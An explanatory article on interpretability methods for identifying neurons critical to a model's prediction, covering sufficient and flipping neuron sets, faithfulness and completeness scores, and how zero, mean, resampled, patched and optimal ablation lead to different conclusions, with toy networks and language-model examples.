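# Finding the Neurons Critical to a Prediction by Subset Selection and Ablation

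## What it means for neurons to be critical to a prediction

The neurons critical to a prediction are the units in a neural network that a particular answer depends on. To find them, researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how such networks work internally, silence a group of neurons while the network processes an input and check whether the answer changes. Or they silence all the other neurons and check whether the answer stays the same. A small group that passes either test may explain the answer. Researchers first developed this approach on image classifiers, and most of the work from 2025 and 2026 applies it to language models.

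An October 2026 example comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata published by the American startup Goodfire. Qwen3-32B, an open language model, answers a riddle about the Pride Lands in *The Lion King* with "Scar", the name of the film's villain. The riddle takes two steps, and the first leads to Simba, the film's hero. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives a plainer question with the same two steps: who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*? Goodfire had found a "Lion King" group of 18 neurons in an attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly the model's internal components influence one another and the output on one prompt. When those neurons are removed, the model answers "Simba". Yavuz reports that the probability of "Scar" is then 0.24, compared with 0.91 when 18 random neurons from the same layers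 are removed instead.

Removing 18 neurons might make a network fail at riddles simply by damaging it. The random control's 0.91 is good evidence that this much damage in these layers does not cause the failure. However, Yavuz could not learn from the public write-up how Goodfire chose the group's size, which intervention it used to remove the neurons, or what effect removing smaller parts of the group would have had. Yavuz treats these gaps as open questions rather than faults, since Cammarata's broader claims do not rest on this one example, and went on to measure every subset of comparable groups in smaller models.

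Those broader claims are about meaning. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation) have one main function. Being critical is a different property, because a neuron that responds to one clearly describable thing may have no effect on a given answer, and a neuron that nobody can describe may be decisive.

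### Neurons, margins and ablation

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. A neuron is one entry in a layer's list after the layer has applied its nonlinearity (a simple function that, in many networks, sets negative values to zero). The neuron's activation is the value of that entry for a given input.

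In a convolutional image classifier, a small filter slides across the picture and produces a value at every position. These values form a grid called a feature map. Researchers often count the whole map as one neuron and silence all its positions together.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model's neurons as the hidden units of its MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, one of the two main kinds of component in each layer. Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that carries the model's state from layer to layer (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). If the activations in a block are a₁, a₂, … and the fixed vectors are w₁, w₂, …, the block adds a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … to the stream. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct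 pushes the output towards the name "John", both when the prompt concerns the author of the fourth Gospel and when it concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*).

Ablation means overwriting a neuron's activation with another value during a forward pass. The simplest choice is zero, which deletes one term from the sum above. The other terms in that block stay the same, but every later layer receives an altered stream, so the effect on the answer can be larger or smaller than the deleted term suggests. A language model computes each neuron at every token (a word or piece of a word), so an experimenter also has to choose the positions at which to intervene. Yavuz overwrites activations only at the last token of the prompt, the position from which the model generates its answer.

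Researchers measure the effect using logits, the scores the model gives each possible answer at the end of the forward pass. The answers' probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of their logits. The margin m is the logit of the model's answer minus the logit of a chosen alternative, here "Scar" minus "Simba". "Scar" is e^m times as probable as "Simba", so a margin of 2.5 makes it about twelve times as probable. At a margin of zero the two are equally probable, and below zero "Simba" is more probable, so the model no longer answers "Scar".

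The Lion King figures do not include the margin, but they put bounds on it if we assume that the model answers with its most probable token. With the random neurons removed, "Scar" has a probability of 0.91 and "Simba" has at most the remaining 0.09, so the margin is at least ln(0.91/0.09) ≈ 2.3. With the selected group removed, "Simba" is ahead but has at most 0.76, so the margin is between about −1.2 and 0. Removing the selected group therefore lowers the margin by at least 2.3 more than removing the random one does. It is less clear how far below zero the margin falls, and "Simba" could be only narrowly ahead.

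Ablation requires a forward pass for every group tested. Computing the gradient, the rate at which the margin changes per small change in an activation, takes less computation. One backward pass gives the gradient for every neuron, so it is useful for drawing up a shortlist. However, the gradient describes the effect of small changes, so it can be inaccurate for ablation, which often changes an activation by a large amount.

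Amplifying a neuron shows how its vector can change an answer, but not whether the model's ordinary answer depends on that neuron. The *Neuron Persona Library*, an unsigned project page, describes an experiment that pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons of Qwen3-8B up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI (a smallpox virus, in one case). But the pushes started at 1.25 times the median size of the entire residual stream, so these replies are no evidence that the model needs any of those neurons to give its ordinary reply, that it is Qwen.

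### One prediction, one task, or the whole model

People call neurons critical, or important, with three different targets in mind, and a result about one target does not carry over to another.

The narrowest target is a single prediction, the model's answer to one input. The Lion King group is an example. The drop to 0.24 was measured on one riddle, so it doesn't show whether the same 18 neurons matter to a question about Mufasa or to riddles about other films.

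A class or a task is a broader target than a single prediction. The researcher looks for the neurons behind a kind of behaviour, such as recognising zebras or making verbs agree with their subjects, and averages their effect over many inputs. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control a language model's behaviour on a benchmark of subject-verb agreement. This small number helped revive interest in neurons when much of the field had moved to sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained models that re-express a network's activations as a larger set of features.

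A neuron's average effect across a class can understate or overstate its importance to a single prediction. If removing a neuron changes the answer on one zebra photograph in a hundred, class accuracy falls by only one percentage point, and a class-level search may well miss the neuron even though it is decisive for that photograph. Another neuron may raise the margin a little on every zebra photograph and still be dispensable on each, because the margins are large enough without it.

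The broadest target is the model as a whole, usually measured by the loss, which is how far off the model's predictions are across ordinary text. Tigges and colleagues kept only the most strongly activated neurons in each layer at each token and set the rest to zero. They tested a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel MLP blocks ("experts"), and left one always-active expert untouched. Keeping the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, about 7.8%, raised the loss by only 2.9%. In the forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep to hold the loss increase to that same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed per token rises about twentyfold from the smallest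 model to the largest.

These figures bear on whether small explanations are possible, and the Gemma numbers are not encouraging, since a fifth of the model's neurons on each token is far more than 18. But the figures measure something different. The budget covers the model's entire spread of predictions, not just its top answer. The test also keeps neurons because their activations are large, which doesn't prove that any given answer would change without them.

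Mixing up the targets leads to mistaking a neuron that the model needs in general for one that explains a particular prediction. If removing a neuron breaks the model in general, that neuron will look critical to any prediction examined.

### Why the question concerns groups

An answer usually depends on more than one neuron. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong generally requires changing many neurons. An answer can depend on many neurons in two quite different ways, and a toy network with four neurons is enough to show both.

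Call the neurons A, B, C and D, let each have an activation of 1, and let the margin be

m = 3·min(1, A + B) + 2C + D − 3.5.

With all four present, the margin is 3 + 2 + 1 − 3.5 = 2.5. Setting A to zero lowers the sum A + B from 2 to 1, but the first term counts that sum only up to 1, so the margin stays at 2.5. The same happens if only B is set to zero. If both are set to zero, the first term vanishes, the margin becomes 2 + 1 − 3.5 = −0.5, and the answer flips. Either neuron can make up for the loss of the other, so a researcher who tested neurons one at a time would measure an effect of exactly zero for each and rule both out.

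Removing C lowers the margin to 0.5 and removing D lowers it to 1.5, so neither removal alone flips the answer. Removing both lowers the margin to −0.5 and flips it. No backup is involved here, since the two effects add up to push the margin below zero. Flipping an answer this way may take two neurons or two hundred, depending on the starting margin.

Backup occurs in real language models, though the two findings Yavuz points to are not about single neurons. Wang and colleagues found backup attention heads, which take over when the experimenter ablates the heads that normally do the job. McGrath and colleagues described the Hydra effect, in which later layers compensate for an ablated layer. In both cases, the measured effect of removing one part understates what that part was doing before.

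Groups also matter for reasons that ablation scores alone do not show. A list of what each neuron does alone may omit what two of them do together. In *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the Hindustan Times reported a worry of Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, that one can understand part of what a neuron does without any guarantee of having the complete picture. The article gives the fanciful example of a neuron for pointed objects that serves a sinister plan only when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

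### From lesions to subset selection

Inferring what a part does from the effects of damaging it is older than neural networks. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient who had lost almost all speech, found damage in the left frontal lobe, and inferred that speech depends on that region. Neuroscientists later made such lesions deliberately in animals. In the 1920s the psychologist Karl Lashley removed pieces of cortex from rats that had learned mazes, and found that their performance depended more on how much he removed than on where. This was early evidence that a function need not be confined to one place.

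Researchers applied the lesion method to artificial networks by silencing one unit at a time and measuring how much accuracy the network lost. These experiments are much easier to control than those in animals, where a lesion is permanent and never exactly the size the surgeon intended. A programmer can restore an ablated neuron and run the same input again with a different group removed, as often as the computing budget allows, but must choose which groups to try. In 2018, researchers working on image classifiers first posed the choice of critical neurons as subset selection, which means picking the small set of neurons in the network on which the prediction depends.

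Such a set is hard to find, and finding one doesn't establish why removing it changes the prediction. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than the one in the Lion King demonstration, contains nearly 10⁸⁶ different groups of 18 neurons, too many to test individually. If removing a group turns "Scar" into "Simba", the model may need those particular neurons to produce "Scar". But the group may also be one of many whose removal would have the same effect, or its neurons may carry a general signal unrelated to the film.

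## Stating the question: neurons that suffice and neurons whose removal changes the answer

To find the neurons that the answer "Scar" depends on, we can look for a small group that produces the answer without the others, or for a small group whose removal changes the answer. Both problems are precisely defined, and they can have quite different solutions in the same network.

### The two problems in symbols

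Let N be the neurons under study, either every neuron in the network or a shortlist. For any subset S of N, let m(S) be the margin when the neurons in S keep their activations and we ablate the rest of N. Then m(N) is the ordinary margin, and m(∅) is the margin with all of N ablated.

S is a sufficient set if the answer stands with only S kept, that is, if m(S) ≥ 0. The first problem is to find the smallest one:

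minimise |S| subject to m(S) ≥ 0,

where |S| is the number of neurons in S. S is a flipping set if ablating it changes the answer while all the other neurons run normally. Those others are N∖S, the neurons of N that are not in S, so the second problem is:

minimise |S| subject to m(N∖S) < 0.

So S is a flipping set exactly when N∖S is not a sufficient set. The two problems still differ, because the complement of a small flipping set is a large set that is not sufficient, and a search for small sufficient sets would never find it.

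The margin also depends on which rival answer is chosen. After an ablation, "Scar" may still score higher than "Simba" but lower than some third word. To test whether the model still answers "Scar", a researcher has to compute the margin against the highest-scoring other answer in each run.

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, give the same pair of definitions for the pixels of an image. A sufficient explanation is a minimal group of pixels that restores the original class when all other pixels are masked. A necessary explanation is a minimal group of pixels that changes the class when masked, with all other pixels visible. Replacing pixels with neurons and masking with ablation gives minimal sufficient sets and minimal flipping sets.

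"Minimal" means that no proper subset also qualifies. A minimal set need not be the smallest, since another set with fewer neurons may qualify. Testing whether a set is minimal requires dropping neurons in combination as well as one at a time. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a toy circuit of three parts in which dropping any one part breaks the match with the full network, but dropping a particular two together preserves it.

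### The four-neuron example in full

The network's four neurons, A, B, C and D, have only 16 subsets, so it is easy to test them all. The network's margin is 3·min(1, A + B) + 2C + D − 3.5, and ablation again means setting a neuron to zero.

Removing any single neuron leaves the answer unchanged, so no neuron is individually necessary. Removing {A, B} or {C, D} flips the answer, while removing any of the other four pairs leaves a margin of at least 0.5. The minimal flipping sets are therefore {A, B} and {C, D}. Every group of three contains one of these pairs, so removing all three neurons also flips the answer, but the group is not minimal.

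Keeping only some of the neurons gives a different list. No single neuron suffices, since A or B alone gives −0.5, C gives −1.5 and D gives −2.5. Among the pairs, {A, C} and {B, C} give 1.5 and {A, D} and {B, D} give 0.5, which is enough, but {A, B} and {C, D} give only −0.5. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C} and {B, D}.

So {A, C} and {B, D} are both sufficient, although they have no neuron in common. The decision still depends on all four neurons, in the sense that each belongs to a minimal flipping set. Every sufficient set here also shares a neuron with every flipping set. Kelly and Chockler prove that this holds for any classifier that never stops predicting the class when more of the input becomes visible.

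Something close to the A-and-B arrangement exists in a real model, Llama-3.1-8B. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in six of its layers that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". They measured effects with the KL divergence, which is zero when two next-token probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. On 100 prompts, they ablated all the other MLP neurons in those layers except four that matter on a large share of all prompts, and then tried all 64 subsets of the six.

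With all six neurons kept, the mean divergence from the model's normal prediction was 0.06. Removing any one of them left it between 0.06 and 0.07, so a test that removed neurons one at a time would have missed all six. Removing two particular neurons raised it to 0.65, removing a third neuron as well raised it to 2.20, and removing all six raised it to 4.56. The neuron with the strongest effect alone, in layer 14, lowered the divergence to 0.68 when it was the only one of the six kept, even though removing it from the full group had almost no effect.

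Other groups have much less backup. In a group that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. That neuron is indispensable within the reduced network, where most of the neighbouring neurons are already gone, but the full model might still work without it.

### Variants of the two problems

Many researchers fix the number of neurons in advance and look for the k neurons that leave the highest margin when kept, or the lowest when removed. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) defines the keep version for a single image as choosing at most κ neurons so that the network's response with only those neurons is as close as possible to its original response. Such a search always returns a set, even if keeping that set doesn't preserve the answer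 or removing it doesn't change the answer. In the four-neuron network with k = 1, removing C lowers the margin most but doesn't change the answer.

Another option is to replace the limit with a penalty per neuron. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) selects connections between components in this way, minimising the loss in the model's performance plus a term for the size of the selection. The size of the penalty can determine whether the selected set is sufficient. Suppose a researcher maximises m(S) − λ|S| in the four-neuron network, where λ is the penalty. For λ below 1, the best sets are {A, C, D} and {B, C, D}, and for λ between 1 and 2 they are {A, C} and {B, C}. For λ between 2 and 3, the best choice is A or B alone, which has a margin of −0.5 and so no longer preserves the answer.

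The problems also depend on which inputs they cover. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out some behaviour, here a subset of the neurons. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) distinguish local circuits, which match the network on a finite set of known inputs, from global circuits, which match it on every possible input. For a set of inputs, the researcher has to specify whether the neurons must preserve the answer on each input or only on average. Preserving it on each input is a much stricter requirement, because the chosen neurons must then include a sufficient set for every input.

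A flip is a yes-or-no outcome, and some researchers prefer to require that the margin drop by a stated fraction. If losing half the margin is enough, C becomes critical by itself in the four-neuron network, because removing it cuts the margin from 2.5 to 0.5. If the kept neurons must preserve 90% of the margin, no pair is sufficient, and the smallest sufficient sets are {A, C, D} and {B, C, D}.

Kelly and Chockler give a practical reason for such a threshold. A classifier labels one of their photographs "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6, but the small group of pixels that suffices for the label gives a confidence of only 0.04. Their stricter definition therefore requires the confidence to stay above a chosen fraction, δ, of the original.

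Shilov and colleagues apply thresholds to the change in the whole next-token distribution. A group counts as necessary on a prompt if removing it causes a KL divergence of at least 0.7, and as sufficient if removing the other MLP neurons in the same layers causes a divergence of at most 0.2. Their third condition is that removing the group along with those other neurons must also cause a divergence of at least 0.7. Without this condition, a group might count as sufficient in layers that the prediction did not need, where keeping no neurons would work just as well. The first problem above has the same weakness, since its solution is the empty set whenever m(∅) ≥ 0.

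Removing neurons can change the output distribution a lot without flipping the answer. One group in the collection consists of two neurons that suppress the word "fraction". On the prompt "we could conceivably give", removing both raises the probability of "fractions" from 0.21 to 0.74, but "fractions" is the model's top answer before and after.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Two standard scores put the keep test and the removal test on a common scale. In the form that Arora and colleagues use, with E for the average over a set of inputs, they are:

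Faithfulness(S) = E[m(S) − m(∅)] / E[m(N) − m(∅)]

Completeness(S) = E[m(N∖S) − m(∅)] / E[m(N) − m(∅)]

The denominator is the part of the margin that the neurons in N account for together. Faithfulness is the share of it that remains when only S is kept, and is ideally 1. Completeness is the share that remains when only S is removed, and is ideally 0, so a lower score is better despite the name. Arora and colleagues measure the margin between the right and wrong forms of a verb ("are" and "is" after "The parents"). With about 200 neurons, they come close to both ideals on sentences they had not used to select the neurons.

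In the four-neuron network m(∅) is −3.5 and m(N) is 2.5, so the denominator is 6.

| Group S | Margin with only S kept | Margin with S removed | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| {C, D} | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| {A, C} | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| {A, D} | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| {A, C, D} | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| {A, B, C} | 1.5 | −2.5 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

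The row for {A, C, D} shows why to report both scores. The set has perfect faithfulness, but removing the three neurons still leaves half of the effect, all of which comes from B. A researcher who measured only faithfulness would wrongly conclude that B plays no part.

Completeness alone can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose an answer requires two neurons to be active together. Removing just one destroys the whole effect and gives a perfect completeness of 0. But keeping only that neuron preserves none of the effect, and one cannot tell from the score that the other neuron is also needed.

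*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) generalizes this to circuits built from AND gates, which need all their inputs; OR gates, which need only one; and ADDER gates, which sum their inputs. The smallest set of connections with the best possible faithfulness contains every input to the AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate. The smallest set with the best possible completeness contains every input to the OR and ADDER gates but only one input to each AND gate. The four-neuron network, in which A and B form an OR gate and the rest is addition, follows the same pattern. Three neurons are enough for a faithfulness of 1, but all four are needed to bring completeness to 0.

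Kelly and Chockler combine the two tests by defining a complete explanation as a minimal set that is both sufficient and necessary (here, sufficient and flipping). In the four-neuron network, no pair passes both tests, but every group of three does. So even this stricter definition leaves four equally good answers, each of which omits a neuron that takes part in the decision.

Averaging scores over many inputs can also hide a changed answer. On a single input, the scores determine whether the answer stands. In the four-neuron network, the answer flips when faithfulness falls below 3.5/6, or about 0.58, where the margin reaches zero. Suppose ten inputs all have this network's margins, and a group of neurons preserves the full margin of 2.5 on nine of them but leaves −0.5 on the tenth. The group's average faithfulness is 0.95, but its answer on the tenth input is wrong.

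### Two senses of "necessary"

Researchers usually claim that a group of neurons S is necessary because removing it from the running network changes the answer, so that m(N∖S) < 0. A stronger claim is that no selection from the remaining neurons could support the decision, so that m(T) < 0 for every group T within N∖S. Adolfi and colleagues likewise distinguish neurons that are necessary in the network's current configuration from neurons that belong to every circuit capable of the behaviour.

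In the four-neuron network the two senses agree, because no neuron there ever lowers the margin. If all the remaining neurons together cannot hold the answer, no part of them can. The senses come apart once some neuron works against the answer. Take three neurons P, Q and R, each active at 1, with

m = 2P + 2Q − 2R − 1.

With all three present, the margin is 1. Removing either P or Q lowers it to −1 and flips the answer, so each is individually necessary in the first sense. But both are needed only because R lowers the margin. Either P or Q alone gives a margin of 1, so the network can produce the same answer without P.

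Real classifiers also behave in this uneven way. In one of Kelly and Chockler's images, a small group of pixels is enough for the label "ladybug". Adding at most 20 more pixels changes the label to a young newt, but the whole image is again labelled "ladybug". Kelly and Chockler therefore also define a stronger sufficient explanation, which must preserve the label whatever other pixels are visible. In the three-neuron network, {P, Q} meets this standard but {P} does not, because P and R together give −1.

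The "an" neurons may show the same thing. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", Shilov and colleagues found a median divergence of 4.99 after removing the six neurons, but 3.15 after also removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers. Some of those other neurons may push the prediction further from the original once the six are gone. The divergence is not a margin, though, so this doesn't establish that the original answer returned on any prompt.

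Testing the stronger sense means looking for a substitute after the removal. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) does both tests on circuits for telling living from non-living things, though these circuits are made of connections between components, not neurons. Removing the 20 highest-ranked connections brought faithfulness below 0.1 in every model, and removing 20 others did no comparable damage. The researchers then deleted the circuit from the network's graph, searched what was left, and found no strong backup circuit. This is better evidence of necessity than the drop alone, although the search may have missed a substitute.

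More than one group can be necessary, even in the stronger sense. In the four-neuron network, every set of neurons that can support the decision includes at least one of A and B and at least one of C and D. Both pairs are therefore necessary in both senses, and they share no neuron. Yavuz tested every subset of 12-neuron groups on two-step questions like the one about *The Lion King*. In 17 of the 28 cases where removing the whole group flipped the answer, at least two minimal flipping subsets had no neuron in common. The smallest flipping subset had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and the model.

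### Neurons that carry information without being used

All the criteria so far require an intervention. A researcher can instead select neurons by how much information their activations carry about the prediction, which can be estimated by recording the activations as the network runs. *NeuCEPT* (Vu, Nguyen and Thai, 2022) does this with image classifiers to find out whether a network uses different mechanisms to reach the same label on different images, such as "goldfish" for a single fish and for a shoal.

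Their criterion is mutual information. If Y is the prediction and Z_S stands for the activations of the neurons in S, then

I(Z_S; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z_S),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the prediction, in bits, and H(Y | Z_S) is the uncertainty left once the activations are known. Vu and colleagues start at the last hidden layer and look for the neurons with the most information about the output for the class. They then move back a layer at a time, looking for the neurons with the most information about those already selected. In each layer the ideal solution is a Markov blanket, the smallest group that leaves the layer's other neurons with nothing to add about the target. They assume, as is usual in that field, that there is only one.

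Mutual information describes variation across inputs. With a single input nothing varies, so mutual information is zero for every neuron and cannot show which neurons matter to that prediction. Even across many inputs, it can pick out different neurons than ablation does.

For example, suppose the four-neuron network runs on a set of inputs for which A and B are always active, D is always silent, and C is active half the time. The margin is then 2C − 0.5, which is 1.5 when C is active and −0.5 when it is silent. C alone determines the answer on these inputs, so it carries one bit of information about the answer. Suppose we add a neuron E that copies C's activation but has no outgoing connections. E also carries one bit, but ablating it has no effect on the output.

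The blanket is no longer unique either, because {C} and {E} both qualify. If E were a slightly noisy copy of C, the true blanket would be {C} alone, but telling the two apart could take a great deal of data. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between highly correlated neurons is difficult, and for their statistical method they recommend grouping such neurons and letting one represent each group. If that representative is E, the list of critical neurons includes one that the network does not use. They also point out that activations contain patterns a model need not use for its prediction, and they aim their objective at the class in question to exclude them. That removes patterns unrelated to the answer, but not E's, which is as closely related to the answer as any can be.

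The opposite error is just as easy to construct. A and B never vary on these inputs, so they carry no information about the answer, separately or together. But whenever C is active, removing both lowers the margin from 1.5 to −1.5 and flips the answer.

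## Choosing what replaces a removed neuron

In the four-neuron network, removing A and B by setting their activations to zero can flip the answer, even on a set of inputs where both are always active. Replacing their activations with the average over those inputs has no effect, because each activation is already 1 and so is the average. Neurons that are critical under one replacement may therefore not be critical under another.

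If neuron i in a language model has activation aᵢ and fixed output vector wᵢ, replacing aᵢ with r adds (r − aᵢ)wᵢ to the residual stream. The choice of r therefore determines how much the stream changes and what information later layers receive instead.

### Zero and the mean

Zero ablation sets aᵢ ← 0 and tests what the model does when the neuron contributes nothing. It needs no reference data. For a ReLU neuron, zero is also an ordinary value, because the neuron outputs zero whenever it is inactive. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that, in general, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for the model.

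We can split the activation on an input x into two parts, aᵢ(x) = μᵢ + δᵢ(x), where μᵢ is the neuron's average and δᵢ(x) is its departure from that average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes this split for attention heads. Zero ablation removes both parts. If a neuron's activation is always close to 5, it adds nearly the same vector to the stream every time, and the later layers could rely on that vector throughout training. Zeroing the neuron may therefore do a lot of damage even though its activation hardly distinguishes one input from another.

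The constant part often matters. To a first approximation, zeroing a neuron lowers the margin by a·g, where g is the margin's gradient with respect to the activation. Averaged over prompts, this is

E[a·g] = E[a]·E[g] + Cov(a, g).

The first term comes from the average activation, and the second from the covariance between the activation and the gradient. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares two such terms for sparse autoencoder features. The covariance term was larger in 52% of the estimates for GPT-2, but in only 34% for Gemma-2-2B and 17% for Llama-3.1-8B.

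Mean ablation sets aᵢ ← E[aᵢ(x′)], the average over a reference set of inputs x′. It keeps μᵢ and removes only δᵢ(x), so it tests whether the answer depends on the neuron departing from its usual level. That level depends on the reference set. An average over questions about capitals preserves whatever those questions have in common, which an average over ordinary text does not preserve. If the set includes the input under study, the average also retains some of that input's signal. Yavuz included it in a first pilot, then switched to a separate set of prompts.

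A neuron's average can also be a value that the neuron never takes. Suppose in the four-neuron network A and B are both active on half of the reference inputs and both silent on the other half, while C and D are always active. A and B then each average 0.5. On an input where both are active, mean ablation reduces their sum from 2 to 1, which is still enough for the full first term, so the margin stays at 2.5. Mean ablation therefore shows no effect, even though the answer flips whenever both neurons are silent.

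### Values from another input

Resampling sets aᵢ to aᵢ(x′), where x′ is an input drawn at random from the reference set. It tests whether the answer depends on the neuron's value for this particular input. In the example just given, copying A and B from one random input flips the answer half the time, because both neurons are silent on half of the inputs. If the experimenter draws a separate input for each neuron, both are silent only a quarter of the time. The values for a group of neurons should therefore come from the same input, unless the aim is to break the relationship between the neurons.

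Resampling usually changes a neuron's activation more than mean ablation does. If the activation has variance σ² across inputs, the average squared change is σ² under mean ablation and 2σ² when the replacement is an independent draw. The typical change is therefore √2 times as large under resampling, which can make resampling more damaging simply because the change is larger.

A resampled value also brings in information about the wrong input. Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* distinguishes deletion, in which the model loses information about its input, from "spoofing", in which the replacement supplies misleading information. The paper gives the example of a classifier with two possible inputs and one component that tells them apart. A sensible output when the component's information is missing is 50% for each label, but if the component takes its value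 from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label with complete confidence. Only the first result measures what the model loses without the component.

Patching replaces a neuron's activation aᵢ with aᵢ(xₛ), its activation on a source input xₛ that the experimenter chooses. A good source differs from the original only in the information under study. To find the components that make GPT-2 complete "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18" with a later year, researchers copy activations from the same sentence with 1801 as the first year, which makes every two-digit completion about equally valid. A neuron that distinguishes 1889 from 1801 may then show an effect, but one that responds to any sentence about years will not, because its activation is much the same in both.

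Replacing neurons with counterfactual values limits what a keep test can establish. Arora and colleagues gave the neurons outside their subject-verb circuits values from a counterfactual example, so even when a circuit came close to perfect faithfulness, the excluded neurons still carried whatever the two sentences had in common.

Patching also needs sentences whose tokens line up. Li and Janson give the pair "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The word "not" shifts every later word by one position, so copying position by position puts the activations for "a" where those for "city" should be. Even when the tokens line up, the patch can change the answer by adding information. If activations copied from a question about Simba change the model's answer from "Scar" to "Simba", they may have supplied "Simba" rather than removed what supported "Scar".

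### Twelve neurons and ten capital cities

In Yavuz's first study, two replacements led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capitals, each with two options, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm", after a prompt containing three worked examples. The margin compared the correct letter with the other one. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons from layers 14 and 21: the six with the largest measured effect when zeroed alone, and the next six by a gradient estimate.

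| Intervention at the last token | Median fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| Zero the 12 selected neurons | 27% |
| Zero 12 random neurons | about 0% |
| Use the selected neurons' average over other capital questions | about 0% |
| Copy them from a question with the same correct letter | about 0% |
| Copy them from a question with the other correct letter | −1% (a slight rise) |

The selected neurons pass several other common checks. Their individual effects add up almost exactly to their combined effect, no pair interacts noticeably, and the effects of different subsets keep nearly the same ranking when Yavuz rephrases the question. One neuron in layer 14 has the strongest effect on all ten questions, and still does when the two options swap places. On ten new questions, zeroing the same group lowers the margin by 24%, while zeroing random neurons raises it by about 1%.

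The results disagree because zeroing changes the activations much more than the other two replacements do. The median size of a selected neuron's activation is 2.53, but its median distance from its own average on the other questions is only 0.12. Zeroing therefore moves a typical neuron about 21 times as far as mean ablation does, and roughly 15 times as far as resampling does. If the effect were proportional to distance, a 27% fall under zeroing would correspond to a fall of only 1% or 2% under the other two replacements.

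So the model does rely on these neurons despite the near-zero results, but their signal is almost the same for every question, and Yavuz found no evidence that it contains anything about Paris in particular. A constant signal cannot itself indicate whether A or B is correct. It may help later layers turn the information from other neurons into a clear choice of letter, although Yavuz did not trace such a route.

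The group is also not a flipping set, because none of its 4,096 subsets lowered the margin by even half when zeroed. But a random control alone would have made the group seem to store facts about capitals. Replacing its activations with those from other questions removes that impression.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson ask how well the model could do without any of a component's information about the input. They replace the component's activation with the constant that does the least harm on average:

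a* = arg minₐ E[L(M(x, a), M(x))].

Here M(x) is the model's normal output on an input x, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L is the loss, for which they mostly use the KL divergence. The average is over a set of inputs for one task.

No replacement chosen independently of the input can have a lower expected loss than the optimal constant. Zero and the mean are themselves constants, so neither can do better. Resampling draws a constant at random, so its expected loss is an average of the losses of many constants, which cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Since the optimal constant also carries no information about the particular input, Li and Janson attribute any additional loss under the other methods to spoofing.

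They find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. The recipe in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, is to train for at most 1,000 steps on batches of 20 examples and to stop early if the loss on separate examples has not improved for 150 steps.

The additional loss can be large. Li and Janson ablated each of the 156 attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2-small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. The choice of replacement also changed how the components ranked. The correlation with the ranking from patching was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling, and 0.59 for zero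 ablation. A head or an MLP block has many coordinates to optimise but a neuron has only one, so the reduction in loss may be smaller for single neurons.

Optimal ablation also lowers the measured loss of small circuits. On the same task, Li and Janson searched for circuits of 1,000 connections out of 32,491, with a separate search for each replacement. The loss with optimal constants was 62% lower than with means, 88% lower than with resampling and 32% lower than with patching. They did not test zero in this experiment. A researcher who sets a limit on the loss can therefore meet it with fewer connections by using optimal constants, so the reported size of a circuit depends partly on how everything outside it is replaced.

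Because the constants are trained to make the reduced model succeed, they may account for some of its performance. Li and Janson checked random circuits of 400 to 500 connections. With optimal constants, these had an average loss of 2.72, compared with 0.18 for a selected circuit, so the constants cannot make just any circuit perform the task. They could still help a selected circuit work in a way the full model never does, as Li and Janson acknowledge.

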